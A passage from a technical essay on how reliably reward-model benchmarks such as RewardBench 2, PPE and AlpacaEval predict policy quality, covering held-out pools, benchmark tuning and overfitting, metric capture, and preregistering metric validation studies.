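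The Athene models need particular care because their policies took the top two places and four of PPE's nine authors also appear on the Athene release that the paper cites. Voters didn't know which policy they were judging, and nothing suggests that anyone favoured Athene. But people who build both a reward model and a benchmark may use similar data or similar ideas of a good answer for both, a connection that other developers' reward models would lack.

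Removing Athene lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.28 partly because it narrows the range of accuracies, with the highest in the pool falling from 66.6% to 62.4%. By the formula given earlier for RewardBench, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation to about 0.55. The rest of the drop could easily be chance, since the 95% interval around 0.28 for the seven remaining reward models runs from −0.60 to 0.85, which includes both 0.71 and zero.

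The same data can also be read more favourably. If Athene had been the held-out developer, accuracy would have correctly ranked both of its reward models above the other seven, and in the right order. Without Athene's models, the other six metrics all correlate negatively with the Arena scores. PPE is therefore better evidence for choosing accuracy over the other metrics than for any particular value of accuracy's correlation.

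### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out pool gives an unbiased estimate only the first time it is used. If the team revises a failed metric and retests it on the same reward models, the pool gradually becomes part of the selection. With 17 held-out reward models, the best of ten worthless independent metrics has a median correlation of 0.38, the same as in an ordinary search.

Feedback from the holdout set makes the problem worse, because researchers can combine whatever seemed to work. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* using simulated data with random labels. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples and 10,000 attributes. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was about 63% accurate on the holdout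 set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
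3. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any query result can depend on a single data point. An analyst who can barely learn anything about individual holdout examples can't tailor a classifier to them. The analyst can therefore query the holdout set a very large number of times, provided that only a limited number of those queries expose overfitting. In the simulation, the algorithm kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

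Thresholdout needs thousands of data points, so it won't work for pools of reward models. With 17 held-out reward models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.27 on Fisher's scale. With a threshold of two standard errors, Thresholdout would accept a training correlation of 0.70 unless the held-out correlation fell below about 0.32, and the noise it adds would make the results even less precise.

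For small pools, simpler rules are more practical. Someone outside the team can keep the outcomes and release only the correlation for one submitted metric. If the team submits another metric, that person should record the attempt, and the final report should correct for the total number of metrics tested. Adding newly trained reward models from time to time also restores some of the pool's value.

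By this standard, the published pools no longer count as held-out. The outcomes for PPE's nine reward models and RewardBench 2's 17 are in public tables, so anyone developing a metric can calculate its correlation with them in minutes. If a later paper reports a high correlation on either pool, that is not a held-out result unless its authors can show that they finalized the metric without looking at these outcomes.

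### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models between the average benchmark score and the average best-of-N result on seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following. Selection is a minor concern here because the correlation between the two averages is the natural one to report, although pairing each of the six benchmark domains and their average with each of the seven tests and their average gives 56 possible correlations.

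The reward models are a mix of outside models and ones the team trained. The team trained 120, from a few base models and two collections of preference data. Many of the 113 are therefore probably similar to one another, which makes the interval of 0.82 to 0.91 given earlier too narrow. Even with a much smaller effective sample size, though, the evidence of a positive correlation would be strong.

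All the responses also came from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The team tried stronger language models, but too many of their 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models few incorrect ones to reject. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating. Using a weaker language model is reasonable, but it means the 0.87 correlation applies where responses vary a lot in quality. A developer working with a stronger language model should expect a lower correlation.

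### RewardBench 2 under PPO

For PPO, the team again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The 17 reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
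| Llama-based | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark separates the weak Tulu-based reward models from the strong ones. Among the nine strong ones, however, its correlation with the PPO result is about −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies trained on them with PPO span only 1.2, so there was hardly any difference in policy quality to predict. For the same nine reward models, the benchmark's correlation with the best-of-N result is 0.71.

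The team's choice of PPO results may have narrowed the differences further. For each reward model, it reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of training settings. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, just as choosing the best metric does. If scores varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.4 points (an invented figure), the best of ten independent checkpoints would exceed the average by about 0.6, half the range among the nine. Reward models with more runs would gain more. Reporting the best checkpoint also hides over-optimization, since a policy that improves and then deteriorates is scored at its peak. A developer who can test every checkpoint may find that measure adequate, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps would need the final scores.

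### The split by lineage

The three Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but all three produced worse policies than any of the nine strong Tulu-based ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They report that the gap persisted when they reran training with the mismatched reward models and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The Llama-based models also scored highly on other benchmarks, including PPE and the original RewardBench, so the failure isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

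There is good evidence that some kind of mismatch matters. The nine strong Tulu-based reward models averaged 60.1 after PPO and the five mismatched ones averaged 56.4, with no overlap between the two groups' scores. But the five are mismatched in two different ways. The three Llama-based reward models have a different starting point from the policy, while the two trained on Skywork's data share the policy's lineage but differ in their training prompts. The evidence for each explanation therefore comes from two or three reward models.

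The researchers also found the split in the results, so it needs a test on new runs. One test is to train a Llama policy with the same reward models. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should now do better than the Tulu-based ones. If the Llama-based models do poorly again, something else about them is responsible. A wider test would include more model families, which the team avoided because PPO is hard to implement when the reward model and the policy tokenize text differently.

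Pooling these groups can also produce misleading correlations. Among the five mismatched reward models, the ranking by PPO result is the exact reverse of the ranking by benchmark score. Most of this pattern comes from the difference between the Llama-based and Skywork-trained reward models, so it is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems.

### Best-of-N as a screen before PPO

Testing a metric on 14 held-out reward models with PPO would take almost 11,000 GPU-hours at Malik and colleagues' rate of 768 per run. Best-of-N needs only scores for responses that already exist, so researchers may want to test many reward models with it first and run PPO only with the best.

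RewardBench 2's figures support a limited version of this plan. Across all 17 reward models, best-of-N and PPO results correlate at about 0.85. The correlation falls to about 0.18 without the reward model that scored lowest on the benchmark, and it is about −0.11 among the nine strong Tulu-based reward models.

A low cutoff of 45 on the best-of-N result would have worked well, because it would have removed only the two reward models that produced the worst policies. Picking the top three would have worked badly. Those are the three Llama-based reward models, and their policies gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points over the starting policy, while policies from the nine strong Tulu-based reward models gained 5.4 to 6.6.

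Best-of-N is thus reasonable for discarding broken reward models but poor for choosing among decent ones, at least in this pool. I am wary of the exact cutoff because it comes from the same results it appears to explain.

A screen also narrows the range of reward models that reach PPO, which lowers any correlation calculated on those models. Running PPO on a few randomly chosen rejected models would show whether the screen is discarding good ones.

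### Translation metrics and each year's new systems

Machine translation has the longest record of testing metrics on new systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation evaluation* (Wei, 2019) describes how the field's yearly metrics task worked as of 2017. Crowd workers rated translations from that year's systems on a scale from 0 to 100, and the organizers adjusted for how strict each worker was. A system's quality was its average rating. The organizers then correlated each metric's scores with these averages and compared the metrics using Williams' test.

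The organizers of the WMT metrics shared task counted a metric as a winner unless another metric significantly outperformed it. For Chinese-to-English translation, nine metrics won jointly in 2017. Even with new translation systems every year, careful human ratings and a suitable significance test, the organizers still couldn't identify a single best metric, so a pool of nine reward models may not be enough to identify one either.

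A metric's correlation with human judgment also depends heavily on which systems are in the pool. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and its scores match human judgments poorly for rule-based translation systems. Its correlation with human judgment rose when evaluations left those systems out, as Wei notes, even though the metric itself had not improved.

Weak systems can make a metric look better than it is at judging the best systems. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, who found that translation metrics match human judgment much more easily across all systems than among the best ones. The weak reward models in RewardBench 2's PPO pool have the same effect.

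Khayrallah and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in dialogue by training 1,750 chatbots and scoring them with many automatic metrics. The metrics agreed less with one another among the top chatbots. On one set of prompts, 48% of the chatbots were in the top tenth on at least one metric, whereas perfect agreement would have given 10%. This study is weaker evidence because it compared metrics only with one another, not with human ratings. It also counted a chatbot as a top system if any metric ranked it in the top 1%, and that selection alone lowers the correlations between metrics.

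Wei recommends validating a metric on a mix of weak baselines and leading systems built in different ways. For reward models, this works best if researchers also report the correlation among the strong models separately, since developers can usually reject a model trained on flipped labels without the metric.

### Measures of neural network generalization

Research on why neural networks work on data they weren't trained on provides a similar example. Theorists had proposed many measures to predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 of them on over 10,000 trained image classifiers. They systematically varied settings such as network size and learning rate, then checked whether each measure ranked the networks correctly. Several measures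 based on the size of the network's weights did poorly, and some correlated negatively with this gap in performance. Measures of how sensitive the network is to small changes in its weights did best.

With so many networks, chance was a much smaller problem than it is with nine reward models. But *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that averaging over all settings can hide systematic failures. It judged each measure by its worst setting instead, such as one where only the depth of the network changes. By that standard, no measure did better than a coin flip.

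A metric can fail this demanding test and still be useful, for example to a developer who always trains the same kind of policy. But testing on a larger pool of reward models isn't a complete solution. RewardBench 2 correlates strongly with best-of-N results across 113 reward models, yet it was still misleading for the Llama-based ones under PPO. A held-out study should therefore report results separately for each developer, base model and training algorithm, where there are enough models to do so.

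### Duplicates in image captioning benchmarks

Held-out data can also overlap with training data without anyone noticing. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines metrics that learn from human ratings, much as reward models do, to score how well a caption describes an image. Researchers train and test these metrics on three recent collections of ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, which share images.

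The team compared images by their pixels rather than their file names. It found that 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set were also in the Spica training set, almost always with identical ratings. Training and test sets within each collection overlapped little, so the tests in the metrics' original papers were mostly uncontaminated. The problem arose when later work took a metric trained on one collection and tested it on another.

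To measure the effect of the duplicates, Zhang and colleagues retrained a metric called Pearl on Spica without them. Its rank correlation with human ratings on Polaris, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.3 to 57.6. Removing data can weaken any metric, so they compared duplicated test samples with samples whose images Pearl had never seen. The duplicates had raised the correlation by about 6.5 points on the duplicated samples and about one point on the unseen ones. The advantage remained when they kept the duplicates and removed a similar amount of other data. It also grew with every pass over the training data, from 2.5 to 10.4 points, which suggests memorization.

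Duplicates mattered less for another metric, DENEB. Their effect stayed below one point, partly because DENEB's training set contained each duplicated caption once, while Pearl's repeated it 6.4 times on average. The team also used cross-fitting, training five versions of a model that each left out a fifth of the images. Having seen the Polaris duplicates in Spica added 2.1 points for a simple linear model and 8.4 for a small neural network.

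Pearl would have come first on Polaris among the metrics that the team ranked if the duplicates had been included, but without them it came 12th, behind a linear model in fourth place.

Reward model studies could have the same problem in two ways. A metric that learns its weights from preference data may have seen some of the test pairs. Researchers can check for this by comparing the text of the test pairs with the text of the preference data. A held-out reward model may also be a slightly retrained copy of one in the selection pool, published under a new name. Comparing the two models' scores on a few thousand responses would reveal most such copies without any policy training.

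## Benchmarks tuned to correlate with policy outcomes

So far we have assumed that researchers choose among existing metrics. They can also use known policy outcomes while building a benchmark, keeping whatever makes its scores correlate better with those outcomes. This can inflate the correlation far more than choosing among existing metrics does.

People use "tuning" for three practices. First, a benchmark's builders may choose items, domains or weights that raise its correlation with policy quality, which fits the benchmark to one pool of reward models. Second, a developer may compare several finished benchmarks and adopt the one that correlates best. This search involves only a few comparisons, and the usual corrections for multiple comparisons apply. Third, once a benchmark becomes popular, developers may train reward models to score well on it. Even a carefully measured correlation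 may then stop holding, because the new reward models differ from those used to measure it.

### Fitting weights to pure noise

Suppose a benchmark has k domains, and its builders pick the weights that make the weighted average agree best with the outcomes of n reward models. This is a multiple regression. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the weighted average accounts for, and its square root, the multiple correlation, is the correlation between the two. If every domain score is pure noise, the expected value is

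E[R²] = k / (n − 1)

The formula follows from counting the independent directions in which the outcomes can vary. After subtracting their average, n outcomes have n − 1 such directions. Noise is spread equally across them on average, so each direction accounts for an average of 1/(n − 1) of the variation. Weighted combinations of k domains cover k directions, so on average they capture k/(n − 1) of the variation.

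The next table gives the square root of the expected R², which is comparable to an ordinary correlation.

| Noise domains with free weights | 9 reward models | 17 reward models | 50 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

With nine reward models, a weighted average of five domains has an expected R² of 5/8 = 0.625 by chance, or a multiple correlation of about 0.79. The multiple correlation must exceed 0.97 to be significant at the 5% level. With eight domains, the fit is perfect whatever the scores are. Picking the best single domain out of five is much less risky, since the best domain's median correlation by chance is only 0.42.

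PPE has five correctness tests and nine reward models with trained policies. With so few models, fitting weights to five columns of random noise would typically match PPE's reported correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues instead used plain averages and quantiles, which leave much less room for overfitting.

Selecting individual test items leaves even more room for chance correlations. Suppose 1,000 items are all unrelated to policy quality and to one another, and the builders keep the 500 or so that happen to correlate positively with the outcomes of nine reward models. The kept items have an average correlation of only about 0.29 with the outcomes, but their errors largely cancel out when averaged, so their average score correlates with the outcomes at about 0.99. On nine new reward models, the expected correlation would be zero.

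### Sixteen designs for a mathematics benchmark

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives design rules for benchmarks by comparing 16 designs on 14 open reward models. (This is a different study from the similarly titled one of 2024.) It uses mathematics problems because correctness is easy to check. Nine of the reward models score a whole response, and the other five, called process reward models, score each step of a solution.

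The team avoided tuning the designs directly to policy performance, because best-of-N and PPO may favour different benchmarks. Its target was the "degree of overoptimization", written γ, which it measured in four steps:

1. Sample up to 1,024 responses to each problem from a policy and let the reward model pick its favourite.
2. Plot the accuracy of the picks against how far the selection has moved the output away from the policy's usual responses, and fit a curve g.
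3. Fit a second curve f for selection by the true standard.
4. Divide the area between the two curves by the area under f.

A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true standard, and a γ near 1 means its selection brings almost no improvement. Measuring γ took over 500,000 inferences per reward model, so predicting γ with a short benchmark would save a lot of compute.

The designs differ in the source and number of their correct (chosen) and incorrect (rejected) responses. Half of the designs appear below, each with the squared correlation between benchmark score and γ for one of the two policies.

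| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Comparison | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF | 1 against 1 | 0.032 |
| Human solution | One from a random model | 1 against 1 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o rewrite of the human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF | 1 against 1 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 1 against 1 | 0.820 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4o in three styles | 1 against 3 | 0.214 |
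| GPT-4o rewrite | Three from random models | 1 against 3 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from random models | 1 against 9 | 0.936 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 3 against 3 | 0.943 |

The first row describes the design of RewardBench's mathematics part. The three styles imitate *RM-Bench* (2024), which presents each answer in concise, detailed and formatted versions.

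Kim and colleagues drew three rules from these results. Chosen and rejected responses should differ in correctness and as little else as possible. Each problem should have several responses to compare. The responses should come from many language models.

Chance can't explain differences this large. The best of 16 worthless designs would typically reach an r² of about 0.23 with 14 reward models. The published scores also show that the last design in the table correlates with γ at about −0.99 both among the nine ordinary reward models and among the five process reward models, so the result doesn't depend on mixing the two types. (The sign is negative because a high γ is bad.)

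The first rule also has a clear explanation. A reward model could recognize human solutions by their length, since they averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4o rewrites averaged 407. One small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% when the correct responses were human solutions, but 20.2% when they were GPT-4o rewrites and the rejected responses stayed the same.

For the third rule, the team compared rejected responses from random models with those from each of four single models. The random mixture gave an r² of 0.820, against 0.497 to 0.752 for the single models, and it also had the highest r² with the second policy.

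### How independent the target was

The tests of these designs are less independent than the number of experiments suggests. Across the 14 reward models, γ correlates at −0.995 with the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling on the same problems, so it is almost a second measurement of the best-of-N outcome. Ranking a correct answer above nine incorrect ones also closely resembles best-of-N. The designs, γ and most of the policy tests use the same 500 problems.

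A set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams provides a better check, because none of them appear in the designs. On these problems, the last design in the table has a correlation of 0.96 with best-of-64 accuracy, compared with 0.22 for the RewardBench design. The advantage carries over to new problems, though this check uses the same 14 reward models.

Kim and colleagues didn't test any of the rules on reward models outside this pool. They extended the approach to code and safety using nine of the same 14 reward models. Their design predicted best-of-16 results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, it reached a Spearman correlation just above 0.6, which has a p-value of about 0.09 with nine reward models.

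Other work gives two of the rules some support. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper from the same group, recommended making chosen and rejected responses similar and using one-to-many comparisons, so the team did not invent these rules after seeing the new results. The 2024 study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found, using a separate pool of ten reward models, that more responses per prompt helped. The rule about drawing responses from many language models depends more heavily on these 14.

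### A suspected case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kim and colleagues suspected this effect because the designs that tracked γ most closely did not best predict PPO results. The last design in the table, which requires every pair to be ordered correctly, had an r² of 0.94 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO. A variant that uses the same responses but scores the share of correctly ordered pairs had an r² of 0.89 with γ and 0.83 with PPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should use γ as a tool and not as the end goal.

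This is sensible advice, but the evidence for a decline is weak. Only ten reward models had PPO results for this policy. The two designs' correlations with those results are 0.86 and 0.91, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.34 under Williams' test. The second policy shows a smaller gap in the same direction (0.89 and 0.91), but seven of its nine reward models are also among the first ten. The PPO results are also noisy. For the first policy, they range from 26.0% to 30.2% on 500 problems, each with a margin of error of about four points.

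A simpler explanation than Goodhart's law is that γ comes from best-of-N sampling, so a design that matches it very closely may be specialized for best-of-N. The researchers suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on getting every ranking exactly right.

### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

Benchmarks for chat models have been tuned for longer than those for reward models. They are usually tuned to correlate with Chatbot Arena, so the unit of analysis is the chat model instead of the reward model, but the statistical problem is the same.

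AlpacaEval gives a chat model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 judges its answers against those of a baseline model. The judge favours long answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the verbosity instructions.

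The team fitted the regression to the judge's preferences, using more than 120 models, and not to the Arena rankings. It did use the Arena to compare ways of correcting for length:

| Scoring method | Spearman correlation with the Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |

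The correlations come from 38 models that had both AlpacaEval and Arena results. Dubois and colleagues tried several formulas for length normalization and reported the one that worked best. They give a bootstrap p-value of 0.07 for the improvement from 0.94 to 0.98, without correcting for the number of methods they compared. Overfitting is a modest concern here, because they chose among a handful of methods and had other reasons for their choice, such as keeping the score interpretable as a win rate. The verbosity experiment is also stronger evidence for the length correction than the 0.04 gain in correlation, since it doesn't depend on the Arena.

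*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, later found a Spearman correlation of 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena on 20 leading models. The drop from 0.98 doesn't show that the correction was overfitted. Most of the 20 models predate the AlpacaEval study, so this was hardly a test on new models. Leading models also differ less in quality, and by the range restriction formula, halving the spread would be enough to lower a correlation of 0.98 to about 0.93.

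### Arena-Hard and its reference ranking

The competing benchmark, Arena-Hard, uses 500 difficult prompts that Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts into topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and complexity. They discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities, as well as topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics.

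They used agreement with the Arena to evaluate the result, but not to select prompts or fit weights, and they compared several versions on the same 20 models. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.71 with Llama 3 70B as the judge to 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo, the default judge, reached 0.93, and combining it with Gemini gave 0.97.

The reference ranking varied as well. Arena-Hard correlates at 0.932 with the general English Arena ranking and at 0.967 with a ranking based only on hard prompts. Adjusting both sides for length and formatting raised the correlation to 0.986, the figure in the abstract. Each reference is defensible. Hard prompts resemble the benchmark's own, and the style adjustment removes a weakness, since asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the adjustment but lowered it slightly with the adjustment. But comparisons between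 benchmarks should use the same reference. On the general ranking, AlpacaEval correlates at 0.919 and MT-Bench, an older benchmark, at 0.899. With 20 models, the 95% interval around Arena-Hard's 0.932 runs from about 0.83 to 0.97.

The filter also worked on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The resulting benchmark correlated with the Arena at 0.915, against 0.455 for 250 random prompts. This is good evidence that the filter is not specific to one prompt collection. The main comparison covers only models that were on the Arena by 13 April 2024, so it can't show whether the agreement lasts as models improve.

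Reward model benchmarks can inherit these choices. *RM-Bench* found that the more accurately a reward model preferred a concise correct answer over a verbose wrong one, the more the resulting policy gained from AlpacaEval's length correction. This supports the benchmark's test for length bias, but the policy outcome is itself an automatic score with its own errors and history of adjustments.

### Metric capture in RewardBench

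Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own. The team saw this as a possible sign of "metric capture" of the first version, meaning that developers had improved their RewardBench scores in ways that didn't carry over to other tests. They say they did not tune RewardBench 2 to their own models, which they had trained for downstream performance or exploration.

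Metric capture is plausible because RewardBench was the most widely used benchmark of its kind and developers had an incentive to score well on it, but at least four other explanations would fit the same pattern.

- The team's own reward models may cover a wider range of quality. If the correlation between the two benchmarks were 0.90 among them, halving the spread would reduce it to about 0.72.
- They come from a few base models, two collections of preference data and one training setup. Reward models that differ in so few ways will tend to rise and fall together on any two benchmarks.
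- RewardBench 2 added new domains, including factuality and precise instruction following. Other developers' reward models may vary more in these skills.
- RewardBench reused existing prompts, and some may have ended up in other developers' training data without anyone aiming for a higher score.

Choosing which reward model to release could also contribute. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the highest RewardBench score will report an inflated score, even if none of the training targeted the benchmark. The same selection bias arises when researchers choose the best of many metrics.

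The direction of the gap would help distinguish these explanations. If developers captured the metric, their reward models should score lower on RewardBench 2 than the team's own models with the same RewardBench score. A narrower range would weaken the correlation without shifting scores in either direction. Comparing reward models from before and after RewardBench's release would also help, although training methods changed over the same period. RewardBench 2 is harder by design, so the average drop of about 20 points between the two versions is not evidence of capture. Reward models must pick the best of four responses instead of two, which cuts the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

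The evidence for something like capture is stronger for AlpacaEval. When Dubois and colleagues introduced the length correction, the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, while a version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The verbosity experiment shows that longer answers alone could have produced the advantage, though the changes in rank don't prove that the developers intended it.

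### The case for tuning

A benchmark is supposed to predict outcomes, so it makes sense to use outcomes when building one. The first design in Kim and colleagues' table pairs a human-written correct solution with a flawed answer from a language model, and it gave developers almost no information about which reward model to use. This weakness was not obvious from the design itself, but comparing designs with actual results exposed it. Researchers in image captioning go further and train their metrics directly on human ratings.

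Fitting is legitimate if the researchers disclose it, constrain it and test the result on new reward models. Kim and colleagues did well on disclosure. They published all 16 designs and every reward model's score on each, so readers can recalculate the correlations and test the Goodhart claim.

The right constraints depend on the size of the pool. Adjusted R² gives a rough idea of how much of a fit will survive:

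adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

For example, suppose builders fit five domain weights and get a multiple correlation of 0.90. The adjusted correlation is about 0.70 with nine reward models and 0.89 with 50. The correlation on new reward models would be lower still, because the fitted weights differ slightly from the best ones. A builder with only nine reward models would do better to weight all domains equally, as RewardBench 2 does with its six. Fitting to something other than the final outcome also helps limit overfitting. The AlpacaEval regression has more than 1,100 parameters, but it was fit to the judge's preferences, so it couldn't overfit the Arena ranking.

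Testing a benchmark on new reward models need not take much compute if the benchmark is meant for best-of-N. To check the mathematics designs, a new reward model would need to score 64 existing responses to each of the 890 problems (about 57,000 responses per policy), plus the benchmark itself.

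## Preregistering a metric validation study

Readers usually have to trust researchers about how many metrics, weights and pools they tried. Preregistration gives readers a dated record to check against the paper. The researchers write down their hypotheses, metrics and analysis before they know any outcomes, then upload the plan to a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it. They can keep the plan private until publication. They can also depart from it if the final paper lists the changes and the reasons for them (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP research*).

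### What a fixed plan can and can't prevent

A preregistered plan makes it hard to choose an analysis after seeing which one works. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from research on how widely social media posts spread. A model was close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts. The same model, with the same data, explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who had tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second.

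If the plan for a metric validation study names one primary metric, the family of comparisons contains only one test. That metric's correlation then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, as long as the team reports it whatever it turns out to be.

Preregistering a correlation across nine reward models does not narrow its very wide confidence interval or stop noisy votes from pulling it towards zero. It also does not improve a poor metric. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can preregister a measure of success that has little to do with how well a model works in practice.

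### A plan for 20 reward models

The table lists the decisions that a team should fix before training the first policy, with entries for an invented study.

| Decision | What it prevents | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Adding or dropping reward models to suit the result | Open reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard today that give one score per response, have at most 10 billion parameters and have no published results for a policy trained with them. A script with a published random seed draws 20, at most two per developer. |
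| Primary metric | Promoting whichever metric did best | Accuracy on version 1.0 of a named benchmark: the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Equal scores count as half. |
| Aggregation over domains | Switching between the mean and the worst domain | Unweighted mean of the six domains |
| Training algorithm and hyperparameter budget | Tuning harder for favoured reward models | DPO from one named 8-billion-parameter model, with 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. One run per reward model, all with the same settings, which the team chose using two reward models outside the pool. |
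| Outcome and checkpoint | Picking the test or checkpoint that agrees with the metric | Final checkpoint. Human raters compare the policy with its starting model on 4,000 new prompts, and the outcome is the policy's win rate. Ties count as half. |
| Coefficient | Reporting the higher of two coefficients | Pearson, with a two-sided test at p < 0.05 |
| Exclusions | Removing inconvenient points | The next reward model in the draw replaces any whose files won't load or whose training crashes twice. Outliers stay in. |
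| Family and correction | Hiding comparisons | One primary comparison, plus four named secondary metrics with Holm's correction |
| Failure | Calling any result a success | Below 0.44, the team reports that it did not confirm the metric. Below 0.37, it also reports evidence against a correlation of 0.70. |

The two cutoffs in the last row follow from the size of the pool. With 20 reward models, a correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be significant, and the 95% confidence interval excludes 0.70 if the correlation is below 0.37. A result between 0.37 and 0.44 would be inconclusive.

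This study has about a 95% chance of confirming the metric if the true correlation is 0.70, and a little over 60% if it is 0.50. A team that tested 74 metrics on the same pool with a Bonferroni correction would need an observed correlation of about 0.69, so a metric with a true correlation of 0.70 would pass only about half the time. Naming one metric in advance therefore makes a real effect easier to detect and the result easier to believe.

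The study also needs enough votes to distinguish the policies. A win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points with 4,000 votes and 1.6 points with 1,000. The spread among PPE's nine policies corresponds to about 2.4 points of win rate, so with 1,000 votes, noise would account for a large part of the differences.

A plan should also describe what happened before registration. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template in which researchers report how many versions they piloted and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. For a metric validation study, the plan should list every candidate metric the team tried and every pool whose outcomes it had seen.

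The team can still compute all its metrics on all 20 reward models before registering, since those scores contain no information about the outcomes. Hofman and colleagues similarly allow researchers to look at the range of each variable and at missing values before registering, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome.

If the team hasn't chosen a metric yet, it can adapt the two-phase form that Hofman and colleagues designed for predictive models. Researchers define the problem in the first part before any training. Before testing, they fill in the second part, which describes the finished model and any changes to the first part. A metric study would first register its pools, outcome and candidate metrics. The team would then pick a metric using the selection pool and register its exact formula before looking at the held-out reward models' outcomes.

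### Planned and unplanned results in one paper

Preregistration separates confirmatory analysis, which tests hypotheses stated in the plan, from exploratory analysis, which looks for new ones. A paper can contain both if it labels them.

Suppose the primary metric in the example has a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome. The confirmatory section would report this correlation, its interval (0.10 to 0.78) and the plan's prescribed conclusion that the metric predicts policy quality to some degree. It would then report the four secondary metrics with their corrected p-values.

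The team then tries thirty variants that were not in the plan and finds that accuracy on coding prompts alone correlates at 0.74. This result belongs in an exploratory section, which should state that it is the highest of thirty. If thirty metrics each have a true correlation of 0.5, the best of them typically reaches about 0.77 with 20 reward models, so 0.74 is no reason to think that coding prompts work better than the other variants. The abstract should give 0.52 as the main result. The next study could use accuracy on coding prompts as its primary metric and test it on new reward models.

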